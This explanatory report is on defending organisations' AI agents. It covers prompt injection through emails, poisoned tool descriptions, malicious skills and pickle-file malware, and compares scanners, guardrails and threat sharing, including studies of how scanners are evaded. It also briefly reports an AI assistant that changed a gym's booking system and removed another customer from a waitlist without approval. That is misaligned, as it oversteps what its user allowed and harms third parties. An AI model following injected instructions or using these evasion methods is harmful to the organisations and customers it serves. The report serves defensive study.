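# Securing AI Agents in Organisations: Scanners, Runtime Guardrails and Shared Threat Intelligence

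## How organisations' AI agents are attacked, and three ways to defend them

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks by calling tools. It can search a mailbox, query a database, edit a file or send a message, and it usually chooses the order of these steps itself. Agent security is the part of computer security that deals with attacks on agents and with the harm they can do even when nobody is attacking them. Agents have the ordinary security problems of software, such as stolen passwords and malicious downloads. They also have a problem specific to language models, which cannot reliably tell text they should act on from text they should only process.

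Organisations defend their agents with scanners, which inspect components before use; runtime guardrails, which check or limit what an agent does while it runs; and shared threat intelligence, which helps them learn from attacks on others. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend some form of all three. The agencies also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but many agents now on sale are built for riskier or more sensitive work.

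### One task, from request to result

Take a retailer that gives its support staff an agent with three tools. One reads the company's mailbox, one queries the customer database, and one sends messages. An employee types: "Answer this morning's emails about late deliveries." What happens next is roughly this:

1. The request goes to the harness, the software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tool calls and keeps its logs.
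2. The harness assembles the context, meaning all the text the model will work from. It includes the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, a description of each tool, and any notes the agent saved in earlier sessions.
3. The model produces a tool call, a structured request to run a function. Here it asks for all emails since midnight that mention a delivery.
4. The harness runs the call and adds the result, say the full text of eight emails, to the context.
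5. The model produces another call, this time to look up the first customer's order, and the loop repeats. Eventually it calls the sending tool, and the employee gets a short report that eight replies have gone out.

Step 4 matters most for security because the text that determines what the agent does next now includes writing from eight strangers, in the same context as the company's own instructions.

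*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 128 papers, rates agents on seven dimensions of flexibility: input trust, access to sensitive data, workflow, actions, memory, tools and user interface. More flexibility makes an agent more useful but gives attackers more opportunities. The retailer's agent would be at the most flexible end for input (anyone can email it), workflow (the model decides the steps) and actions (it can change things as well as read them). It would be less flexible on tools and sensitive data, because both are fixed sets.

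The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes a cruder test in its issue brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*. The test is whether an agent has all three parts of what some practitioners call the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. Such an agent can leak private data to a stranger, and the Forum gives an email agent like the retailer's as an example.

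### Where an attacker can get in

The simplest way to attack a company's agent is to write to the company. For example, an outsider sends a complaint about a late parcel, with a hidden instruction to collect other customers' records and forward them to an outside address. If the model follows the instruction, the harness will run a database query and a send call, both of which the agent is permitted to make. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in what an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in an email, web page or tool result, and direct when the attacker types it into the agent's own input.

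David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why nobody has a clean fix for prompt injection. In SQL injection, an older attack on websites, a visitor types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix in advance which part of a query is data, so the database can never treat that part as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Training and careful labelling can make attacks less likely to succeed, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated, and suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that someone with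 less authority can trick into using its own.

It follows that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. David C takes this design rule from a public exchange between two developers. Applied strictly, it rules out the retailer's agent as described, because that agent can query the whole customer database while reading mail from strangers.

Some harmful emails contain no instructions. Kim and colleagues list "malicious data injection" separately, where the attacker supplies only a false value that the agent then uses in a sensitive operation. For example, an email might give a new delivery address for somebody else's order. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss it. The Frontier Model Forum points out that injected text can also reappear in later tasks, long after the original source has gone, if the agent saves it to memory.

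The second way in is through the tools. Suppose the retailer wants its agent to track parcels and connects it to a courier's MCP server, a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) divides the resulting exposure into four surfaces:

- the tool interface, which covers the descriptions, parameters and return values that reach the model
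- the channel between agent and server
- the server program itself, with its own login system and its own dependencies
- the combinations that arise when several servers and agents work in one task

The first of these is specific to agents. A tool's description enters the context at step 2, before the agent reads any email, so an attacker who controls the description can inject instructions into every task. This is usually called tool poisoning. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) also covers "rug pulls", in which a tool changes after users have come to trust it, and "squatting", in which an attacker publishes a tool under a legitimate or similar name. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that models choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often, which a squatter can exploit.

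A skill is a package of written instructions, often with code, that an agent loads to learn a task. The retailer might download one for handling refunds from a registry, a public site that offers models, skills or tool servers. Both the instructions and the code can carry an attack. The code can do whatever the agent's permissions allow, and an attacker does not need to trick the agent into following the instructions, because agents load skills in order to follow them. *Agent Skill Security* (2026) covers threat models, attacks and defences specific to skills.

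A downloaded model file is a fourth route, though only for organisations that run models on their own machines. Some file formats can hold ordinary malware, code that runs as soon as a program loads the file. The model's numerical weights can also hold a backdoor, a behaviour planted by an attacker that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. Kim and colleagues class backdoors among the most severe attacks but among the less practical ones, because the attacker needs access to the inside of the agent.

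An attacker who steals an agent's credentials can bypass the model. The agent logs in to the database with a secret key or token, and anyone with a copy can log in too. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that thieves get hold of keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them between agents or protect them poorly. The thief's queries appear in the logs under the agent's name, and checks on what the model reads or writes don't detect them.

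The last item on the list, which researchers call specification gaming, needs no attacker. An agent can reach its goal by a route nobody approved. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted a news report about an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also took another customer off a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not undo the change. Similarly, if the retailer's agent were told to reduce unanswered emails to zero, it might archive them unread.

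These six cover most of the ten agent risks in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a list from OWASP, a non-profit project on software security, though that list mixes ways into an agent with the consequences of an attack. The risks outside the six mainly concern groups of agents, which can pass each other forged messages or let one agent's error spread to the rest, and people who approve a harmful action because the agent explained it well. The retailer has only one agent, so the risks from groups of agents matter less to it than the risk of a person approving a harmful action.

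### What each approach inspects, and when

A point scanner inspects one component, such as a model file or a skill, and returns a verdict on it alone. It runs before the component is used, when a registry receives it or the retailer is about to install it. Whoever runs the scan learns the result, and if the registry runs it, every later visitor may benefit. Because the scan happens before use, it can cover the refund skill and the courier's tool descriptions but not the customer's email, which does not exist yet. It also misses a rug pull, which happens after the verdict, unless somebody scans again.

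A runtime guardrail is a check or limit applied to an agent's inputs, outputs or actions while it runs. Some guardrails check text. For example, a small model might examine each incoming email for signs of injection. Others restrict actions, often through a policy engine, which is a program that allows or refuses actions using fixed rules rather than a model's judgement. The retailer could use such a rule to let the sending tool write only to the address a customer wrote from. The Frontier Model Forum calls the text-checking kind probabilistic and the fixed-rule kind deterministic, and advises against relying on detection alone. A guardrail is open if anyone can inspect and run its code, rules or model weights. Other organisations don't learn what a guardrail catches unless someone at the organisation running it tells them.

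Fixed rules can miss some data thefts because existing policy engines judge each request separately, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026). An agent may be allowed to read a customer's record and to send a message, but doing one after the other can amount to data theft. Tallam proposes an engine that remembers what the agent has read during the session and can block a later transmission on that basis.

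Shared threat intelligence is information about attacks, failures or detection methods passed between organisations. It comes from incidents elsewhere or from research, and can include the address a poisoned tool sent data to, a fingerprint of a malicious skill, a rule that detects it, or an account of a near miss (an event that could have caused harm but did not). It comes too late for the first victim, but every recipient can learn from it, possibly before the next attack. It blocks nothing until somebody at the retailer turns the warning into a scanner rule, a guardrail rule, a cancelled key or a narrower permission. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe threat intelligence for agents as still evolving. They say the existing catalogues concentrate on weaknesses of language models and may miss some attacks unique to agents.

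"Scanner", "guardrail" and "intelligence" are names for functions rather than separate kinds of commercial product, and one company may sell all three. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here*, a vendor's account of its own platform, advertises discovery of a company's agents, continuous monitoring of their behaviour and inspection of tool definitions for poisoning in one package. MCP Context Protector, described by Kim and colleagues, sits between agent and server, requires a manual review of tools, and runs guardrail checks on the descriptions and responses that pass through.

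### Measures, and kinds of evidence

Suppose the retailer tests a scanner on 100 skills, knowing that 20 are malicious and 80 harmless. The scanner flags 18 of the 20 and 4 of the 80. Its recall, the share of malicious items it flags, is 18/20, or 90 per cent. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless items it flags, is 4/80, or 5 per cent. The chance that a flagged item is malicious also depends on the base rate, the share of all inspected items that are malicious, which in daily use may be far from the 20 per cent in this test.

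The usual measure of a guardrail is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose a tester sends an agent 50 emails with injected instructions to forward customer records. In 15 cases the model issues the calls the attacker wanted, but a policy engine stops 9 of them at the sending step, so records leave the company 6 times. The attack success rate is 6/50, or 12 per cent. A tester who counted every case in which the model issued the calls would report 30 per cent for the same run, so two published rates are comparable only if both testers defined success the same way. The rate also depends on how hard the attacker tried. A low rate against stock attacks is weak evidence that a defence would withstand an adaptive attack, which is designed or tuned against that particular defence.

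Different kinds of evidence about the three approaches answer different questions. Before anyone runs a test, analysts can reason from the systems' design that a defence cannot detect a certain attack, or that most of its alarms will be false at a given base rate of attacks. This reasoning alone cannot establish how often the defence misses attacks or raises false alarms. Controlled tests can measure those rates because the tester knows which items are malicious, but the results are specific to the attacks and agent tested. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that small changes in wording can alter the results of current agent security evaluations, and that these evaluations only partly reflect real deployments.

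Measurements of deployed systems, such as scans of a public registry, cover real components in the proportions in which they occur. However, nobody has a full list of which components are unsafe. Researchers can count what a scanner flagged and check a sample by hand, but they cannot count the problems that every scanner missed.

Incident reports show that an attack works outside the laboratory, and readers can use a detailed one to consider where a scanner, a guardrail or a timely warning would have changed the outcome. They are poor evidence of how often attacks happen, because organisations publish only some of the incidents they notice and seldom report attacks that a defence quietly stopped.

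Evidence on shared intelligence also comes from older exchanges, in which organisations warned each other of threats well before agents existed. Their records can show whether members contribute or only read, and whether warnings arrive in time to be useful, but applying these lessons to agents relies on analogy. Surveys can measure how many organisations have bought a guardrail, and experts can say what they would do until there is better evidence, but neither source can show whether the guardrail stops anything.

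## What can be argued before any test

### Time of check and time of use

A scanner's verdict describes a component as it was when the scan ran, but the agent uses the component later. Programmers know this problem from operating systems as "time of check to time of use". A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it hadn't. With skills, months can pass between the check and the use. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses what can change in that time.

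A skill's files may change after the scan. The user's approval covers any version of the skill with the same name, including a later malicious one. An organisation can guard against this by recording a hash (a short fingerprint of the files) when it scans the skill and refusing to run files that no longer match.

A hash does not cover anything outside the skill's folder. A script may name a software library without fixing the version, so the computer fetches whatever version is current when the script runs. An attacker can therefore publish a malicious version after the scan. Li and colleagues call such an attack "undetectable" at review, because no malicious file exists anywhere at that point. Skill authors can prevent it with little effort by fixing version numbers.

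Instructions stored outside a skill's package are harder to deal with. In June 2026 the security firm AIR published a test skill that told agents to install a development kit by following documentation on a website AIR controlled. The scanners AIR tried analysed only the files in the package, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that AIR changed the website's content after the scans had cleared the skill. The skill's own hash would have stayed the same. Li and colleagues cite an AIR survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills relied on untrusted outside sources of instructions.

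A runtime guardrail works on the actual email or tool call, so it may catch the altered web page when the agent reads it, but a smaller gap remains between the check and the action. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 multi-step tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment for agents, and found 56 in which one tool call reads something and a later call assumes that it hasn't changed. In a simulated Slack workspace, fusing pairs of calls into single operations cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07. Browser agents have the same weakness, because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, describes work that found this weakness in ten open-source browser agents. A guardrail therefore needs to check each call as close to its execution as possible, ideally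 in the same operation.

A guardrail that acts at the right moment can still miss an attack if it checks the wrong data. Li and colleagues point out that when an agent runs a script from a skill, only the script's output enters the model's context. A guardrail that checks only the context will therefore miss a script that steals files and prints "done", though a limit on network connections could still stop the theft.

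### What a scanner cannot decide

Rice's theorem, from the theory of computation, concerns questions about what programs do, not what their text looks like. If the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, no procedure can answer correctly for every program. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies the theorem to filters on what language models read and write, but it also applies to scanners that inspect a skill's code.

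No scanner can always tell whether a script will ever send out the customer database. Suppose someone takes a program that doesn't send it out and adds a last line that does. The new script sends out the database if and only if the original program finishes. A scanner that was always right could therefore tell whether any program finishes or runs for ever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

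This result is weaker than it may sound. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to real computers, which have finite memory. They add that checking what programs do is still difficult in practice, and give malware detection as a prime example. The theorem also allows a scanner that is right about most scripts, or one that never accepts a harmful script because it rejects every script it cannot prove safe. The second kind would reject many harmless scripts. Glukhov and colleagues discuss the extreme version, a list of pre-approved inputs and outputs, which rules out unexpected ones but makes the system less useful. That may be acceptable for an agent with three tools and one job, like the retailer's, but probably isn't for a general-purpose coding agent.

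A guardrail on actions has an easier problem, since it only has to recognise when a script is sending the database, not predict whether it will. It can still fail when harmless pieces combine into something harmful, which Glukhov and colleagues raise as a separate limit on filters. Tallam tries to address this with a policy engine that keeps a memory of the session.

Written instructions are hard to judge because whether they are malicious depends on the skill's purpose. A backup skill is supposed to "copy the customer folder to this server", but the same instruction in a skill for formatting invoices is theft. Li and colleagues argue that nobody can tell an injected instruction from an intended one without knowing what the skill is supposed to do, and that the skill author's short description is too vague to settle this. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026)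 notes that malicious text may look like ordinary documentation. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of nearly 8,000 skills, concludes that a detector has to consider a skill's task, code and instructions together.

Skill authors could help by declaring what a skill needs. The skill format has an optional field for the tools a skill may use, but the standard does not require software to enforce it. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, applies the field when it authorises tools, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it. A reviewer who relies on the declaration may therefore assume a limit that the software running the skill does not enforce.

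Guardrails need context as well. Lilienthal and Hong built an automatic monitor that looked for unsafe pairs of tool calls using only the tools' descriptions. It caught 25 per cent of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14 per cent in the plans their agent produced. They attribute the low detection rates to a lack of context, because their hand-labelling had also used the employee's request and the agent's plan. A guardrail can have access to both of these, which a scanner at a registry lacks.

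### Why most alerts can be false

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. With base rate π, recall r and false-positive rate f:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Precision is the number of malicious items the detector flags divided by the total number of items it flags. For example, if 1 per cent of 10,000 skills are malicious, a scanner with 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-positive rate flags 90 of the 100 malicious skills and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 90/585, or about 15 per cent. The table changes one input at a time, and all its numbers are also illustrative.

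| Change to the example | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.5% | 90 | about 50 | 65% |
| Base rate rises to 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

Perfect recall barely raises the share of alerts that are correct, while a tenfold cut in false positives raises it substantially. The last row, which has the same proportions as the retailer's 100-skill trial, shows how a scanner can look very good in a test with many malicious samples and then produce mostly false alarms in daily use.

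In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with perfect detection, only two-thirds of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, and about 2 per cent at 1 in 1,000. Axelsson had no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, so he used studies of control rooms in power stations and factories. He inferred that most operators would have lost all faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false.

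I would not conclude that 15 per cent precision is useless, though.

Manually reviewing the 585 flagged skills would find 90 of the 100 malicious ones, whereas reviewing 585 skills at random would find about six. Among the skills the scanner passes, the malicious share falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on who handles them. A registry can hold a flagged skill for a day with little disruption, but a guardrail that stops an agent in the middle of a task interrupts somebody's work each time. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector pointless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

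### Layers, repeated attempts and late warnings

A second detector reduces the number of missed attacks only if it catches some that the first one misses. Suppose that each of two detectors misses 10 per cent of attacks. Together they miss only 1 per cent (0.1 × 0.1) if their misses are independent, but still 10 per cent if they miss the same attacks. For example, running more scanners that read only the package would not have helped to detect AIR's skill. Only measurement can show how much real scanners disagree, and disagreement alone doesn't show that their combined verdict is right.

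False alarms also add up. If each detector flags 5 per cent of harmless items and an alert from either one counts, the combined rate is 10 per cent when the false alarms never overlap and 9.75 per cent when they are independent. In the example of 10,000 skills, two independent scanners would find 99 of the 100 malicious skills, but precision would drop from 15 per cent to about 9 per cent. If both scanners had to flag a skill, recall would fall to 81 per cent and precision would rise to about 77 per cent. An organisation could require alerts from both scanners to block a skill automatically, but from only one to send it for manual review.

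Layers are more likely to fail on different attacks if they inspect different things. For example, a scanner that reads a skill's files and a policy engine that limits where the agent can send data will probably fail on different attacks, while two text classifiers with similar training data may well fail on the same ones.

Repetition favours the attacker. If a filter stops 99 per cent of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99^100). For 300 attempts it is about 95 per cent. These figures are illustrations, and real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker gains nothing by resending the same email to a filter that always produces the same result, but one who adjusts the wording after each failure may need far fewer than 100 attempts. The defender can also respond, for example by blocking a sender after several failures.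 The calculation doesn't apply in the same way to a fixed rule, which blocks a forbidden action on every attempt, provided that the rule covers the action and the software enforces it correctly.

Delay is the main limit on shared intelligence. If a campaign hits victims evenly over 20 days and a warning arrives 5 days after the first attack, at most 75 per cent of victims can benefit. This illustration is optimistic because it assumes that every later victim receives the warning and acts on it at once. If only half do, the figure falls to 37.5 per cent, and it is lower still if the campaign hits most of its victims early. The delay includes the time before anybody notices the attack and the time organisations take to decide whether sharing is in their interest.

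Li and colleagues describe a malicious skill that was installed more than 1.7 million times during July 2026. The hosting platforms removed it within 12 hours of being notified, but copies survived on other sites and on machines where it was already installed, since the skill format has no way to withdraw an installed copy. A warning can still help earlier victims limit the damage, for instance by cancelling stolen keys, and the 75 per cent ceiling leaves out this benefit.

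### Open and closed defences

An organisation also has to decide whether it wants defences that anyone, including attackers, can inspect. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues for defensive tools that users can inspect, adapt and control. NVIDIA launched the alliance in July 2026 and handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit host of open-source projects, on 2 September. The Stack notes that the alliance's members include Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral but not OpenAI or Anthropic. These companies have a commercial stake in the debate, since several of the alliance's members sell products built on open software, while OpenAI and Anthropic mainly sell access to closed models.

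Inspection lets a buyer find out what a tool doesn't check. Anyone who can read a scanner's code can see that it never opens linked web pages, without waiting for a firm like AIR to demonstrate it. Adaptation would let the retailer add rules for its own refund process. With local control, it could check customers' emails without sending them to a vendor, and keep doing so if the vendor withdrew the product. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) adds that relying on a few closed systems creates single points of failure. It cites an attack on Hugging Face, a registry of models, where defenders turned to open models because they could not use closed ones to analyse the attack. This example supports having open models available in an emergency, but it is little evidence that open guardrails stop more attacks.

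The main argument against open defences is that an attacker can practise against them offline. If a hosted filter stops 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who makes 100 attempts leaves around 99 blocked messages for somebody to notice. With a downloaded copy, the attacker can make the failed attempts in private and send only the message that gets through. A publisher also cannot take back what it has released. The Linux Foundation accepts that no single developer can control model weights after their release.

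Supporters of open defences can reply that secrecy gives weak protection. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, cites the principle that security through obscurity is less secure. An attacker may be able to buy a closed product and test attacks on it, and AIR's method relied on a limitation that anyone could infer from what the scanners took as input. But the vendor of a hosted service can limit the number of queries, watch for suspicious ones and change its detector without notice, which it can't do with a copy on the attacker's machine. Publishing code also doesn't ensure that anyone competent reads it.

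NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety* answers a different objection, that people can misuse open models or remove their guardrails. It acknowledges these risks but says they also exist in closed systems. The risk of removal hardly matters for an open guardrail, because an attacker who alters a private copy does not change the one the retailer runs.

A user of an open guardrail can make an attacker's rehearsal against the public version less reliable by keeping some of the configuration private, such as the alert threshold, extra rules or further training on its own data. How well this works depends on how often attacks tuned on the public version also succeed against the modified one, which only testing can establish. Publishing a fixed rule helps attackers less than publishing a text classifier, because knowing which wording passes the classifier may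 be all they need. If the retailer's agent can write only to the address a customer wrote from, an attacker who knows the rule still can't make it send records elsewhere.

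## Controlled tests of scanners for model files

### How loading a model can run code

Suppose the retailer downloads a small model from Hugging Face to sort incoming emails by topic on its own computers. The model file holds the weights, often with settings and other Python objects. Many such files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects.

A pickle file is a list of instructions for a small interpreter inside Python. Most rebuild data, for example by creating a number and adding it to a list. Others import a Python function by name and call it with values stored in the file. Legitimate models need this because Python can rebuild some objects only by calling a set-up function. But the format doesn't restrict which functions a file may call, so an attacker can choose one that runs commands on the computer. The commands run as soon as a program loads the file, before anyone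 uses the model. Security researchers have warned of this danger since 2011, as Kellas, Li and colleagues note in *PickleBall* (2025).

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file stores only the values of the weights, so it cannot call functions. The drawback is that users must get the code for the model's architecture separately, as Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin point out in *SafePickle* (2026).

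Pickle files remain common. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues looked at Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45 per cent contained a pickle file, and 21 per cent offered models only in that format. Developers of well-known language models now mostly publish in safetensors, but people who adapt those models often add a pickle file of training settings. If the retailer accepted only safetensors files, it would avoid this kind of attack entirely but could not use about a fifth of the popular repositories.

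### Ways to handle a pickle file

A static scanner reads the instructions without running them and checks the functions the file imports against a list. The free scanners PickleScan and ModelScan rely mainly on blocklists of functions known to be dangerous, and flag any file that imports one. Fickling uses an allowlist of functions known to be safe, and flags any file that imports something else. Hugging Face runs its own version of PickleScan on uploaded files, alongside commercial scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Checking names is a much cruder test than working out what a program will do, but no static scanner can always work that out.

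A dynamic scanner, such as ModelTracer, loads the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malware can do little damage, and records the calls the file makes to the operating system. It can detect a harmful action whichever function the attacker used, but only if the action occurs during the test. Malware that delays its actions or detects the sandbox may therefore be missed.

A restricted loader replaces Python's normal loader and refuses any function that isn't on an allowlist. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has one called the weights-only unpickler, which has been on by default since version 2.6. Because the check happens during loading, an attacker can't swap the file between the check and its use.

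PickleBall is a restricted loader with a different allowlist for each machine-learning library. It analyses the library's source code to find which functions a normal model from that library needs, and permits only those. Kellas and colleagues compared it with three other tools on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones, some real and some synthetic.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files stopped (of 84) | Harmless files blocked (of 252) |
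|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | static, blocklist | 75 (89%) | 16 (6%) |
| ModelTracer | sandbox | 44 (52%) | 0 |
| Weights-only unpickler | fixed allowlist | 84 (100%) | 95 (38%) |
| PickleBall | allowlist per library | 84 (100%) | 51 (20%) |

Five of the nine files ModelScan missed used functions that weren't on its blocklist. Three fetched further content during loading, which a static scan can't follow, and one made the scanner stop reading early. ModelTracer missed so many because it monitors only a few kinds of request and ignores file reads and writes.

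How often PickleBall blocks harmless models depends heavily on which library they come from. Of the 51 it blocked, 44 came from two versions of YOLO, an image-recognition library. Outside those two versions, it loaded 182 of 189 harmless models (96 per cent), including all 76 from a popular library for comparing sentences. The retailer might therefore lose very little by using PickleBall for an email model.

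Restricted loading detected all 84 files but may still be vulnerable to other attacks. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might combine permitted functions to do harm, although they knew of no such attack. Ohayon and colleagues add that PickleBall depends on the library's source code being safe, so if an attacker has tampered with the library, the allowlist may include the attacker's functions. Someone also has to regenerate the list whenever the library changes.

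### Attacks designed to evade scanners

Kellas and colleagues chose their malicious files to represent current attackers. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) instead looked for what scanners miss, using their tool PickleCloak, which combines program analysis with a language model. They tested four scanners: PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's hosted version of PickleScan, and Protect AI's online service. They found three classes of weakness.

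- **Files the scanner doesn't open properly.** Machine-learning frameworks can load a pickle from inside various archives and compressed files. Liu and colleagues found 22 such loading paths in five frameworks and put an easily recognised attack in each, so a miss meant that the scanner hadn't examined the pickle properly. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22.
- **Errors that stop the scan.** Seven of nine specially made files got past every scanner by triggering an error in it.
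- **Functions missing from the list.** The team found 133 functions, in Python's standard library and three popular packages, that can do harm indirectly or help another function to do so. Protect AI's service, the best of the four, missed 89 per cent of them, and the others missed nearly all.

The peer-reviewed version, *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2026), which appeared at the USENIX Security conference in August, gives the same counts.

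The 89 per cent is a share of the functions that researchers found by searching for harmful ones, so it doesn't mean that the scanner misses 89 per cent of the malicious models on Hugging Face. About half of those functions can only read or write files, use the network or help other functions, rather than run arbitrary code.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) attacked allowlists as well. Their first type of attack uses functions from outside packages that aren't on scanners' blocklists, and their second uses code in a separate file that accompanies the model. The third tampers with a trusted module on the victim's computer, so that a function on the allowlist no longer does what the list's author expected. They inserted each type into 1,000 harmless models and tested five tools on the resulting 3,000 malicious files. They also ran the tools on 3,000 harmless models,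 57 PickleCloak files, and 85 malicious models that an earlier project had found on Hugging Face.

| Tool | Malware found on Hugging Face (of 85) | PickleCloak (of 57) | ShadowPickle (of 3,000) | Harmless files flagged (of 3,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 84 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 84 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fickling | 85 | 57 | 3,000 | 2,834 |
| Weights-only unpickler | 85 | 57 | 2,039 | 54 |
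| ModelTracer | 63 | 45 | 2,681 | 0 |

The first two rows show how much a scanner's measured recall depends on the attacker. PickleScan and ModelScan caught 99 per cent of the malware from Hugging Face but none of the ShadowPickle files. The 99 per cent figure is somewhat inflated, because a detector had already found the 85 Hugging Face files.

Fickling flagged every malicious file but also 94 per cent of the harmless models, so its alerts would barely help the retailer tell the two apart. The weights-only unpickler refused fewer than 2 per cent of harmless models and stopped all 2,000 malicious files of the first two types, but it stopped only 39 of the 1,000 that relied on a tampered module.

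Pradhan and colleagues report a 63 per cent evasion rate for the tampered-module attack, averaged across the five tools, but no single tool had a miss rate near that figure. PickleScan and ModelScan each missed all 1,000 files, the unpickler missed 961, ModelTracer missed 179 and Fickling missed none. An organisation that uses one tool therefore needs the miss rate for that tool.

The attacks also require the victim to install a package or download an extra file. For the first two types, the victim must switch off the weights-only unpickler as well. These steps may not look suspicious, since some legitimate models require them too. But an attacker who can persuade the retailer to install a malicious package may not need a model file. The retailer would have to check the packages a model requires, because a scanner that reads only the model file doesn't check them.

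### What patching fixes

Pradhan and colleagues report that six of eight scanners now detect a representative PickleCloak sample, but one file is limited evidence that scanners have recovered. Of the 57 PickleCloak files in the table, PickleScan caught seven and ModelScan caught none. Two of the six scanners, ModelTracer and the weights-only unpickler, don't rely on a blocklist of functions, so they may have been able to catch the sample without a patch.

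How much a patch helps depends on the type of weakness. A framework can load only a limited number of archive and compression formats, so a scanner's developers can add support for them one by one. They can also make errors less useful to attackers by having the scanner report any file it couldn't finish reading as unscanned, so that the registry can withhold it. Dangerous functions are harder to cover because Python has a huge and growing number of packages. A new blocklist entry stops attackers from reusing a published trick, but they can still search for another function that isn't on the list.

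Weaknesses can also be difficult to fix at their source. Liu and colleagues reported loading paths to the developers of several frameworks. The Keras team patched one, but the TorchServe team considered a similar path an intended feature. NVIDIA patched one path in its NeMo framework and postponed action on another for a year because it couldn't fix it without making the application unusable. Protect AI updated its online scanner in response to some of the reports.

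To address tampered modules, Pradhan and colleagues wrote patches that check whether the Python environment has changed. The patches improved the results of both Fickling and the weights-only unpickler.

Hugging Face's version of PickleScan shows unfamiliar functions to the user. This helped with ShadowPickle, where it marked examples of the first two types as suspicious but not the tampered-module type. The other four scanners on the site flagged none of the examples. But Liu and colleagues warn that users who see many harmless warnings will stop reading them, and that some dangerous functions have innocent-looking names. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98 per cent of flagged files on Hugging Face are flagged wrongly.

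### A detector that learns, and a problem with false-positive rates

Ohayon and colleagues tried to avoid relying on lists of functions. SafePickle counts how often each kind of instruction appears in a file and ignores function names. A classifier then learns which patterns are typical of malicious files. The team collected 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious, and labelled them by hand.

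On test files held back from this collection, their best classifier caught 87.5 per cent of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the harmless ones. These rates are consistent with a test set of only 16 malicious and 130 harmless files, in which missing one more malicious file would lower the detection rate by six percentage points.

When the team ran the same classifier on the models from the PickleBall study, it caught 93 per cent of the malicious files but also flagged 39 per cent of the harmless ones. If 1 per cent of files are malicious, about 2 per cent of alerts would be correct at these rates, compared with about 22 per cent at the first pair of rates. The retailer could reduce false alarms by training a classifier on the kinds of model it uses, but it would need enough labelled malicious files.

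SafePickle also caught all nine files that the team recreated from Liu and colleagues' work, including compressed and nested ones. The set has no harmless files, so this test can't measure false alarms. Liu and colleagues designed their files to evade older scanners, so the test was not an adaptive attack on SafePickle. Ohayon and colleagues leave the question of whether attackers can disguise the mix of instructions to future work. They published their data but not their code, which makes their results harder for others to check.

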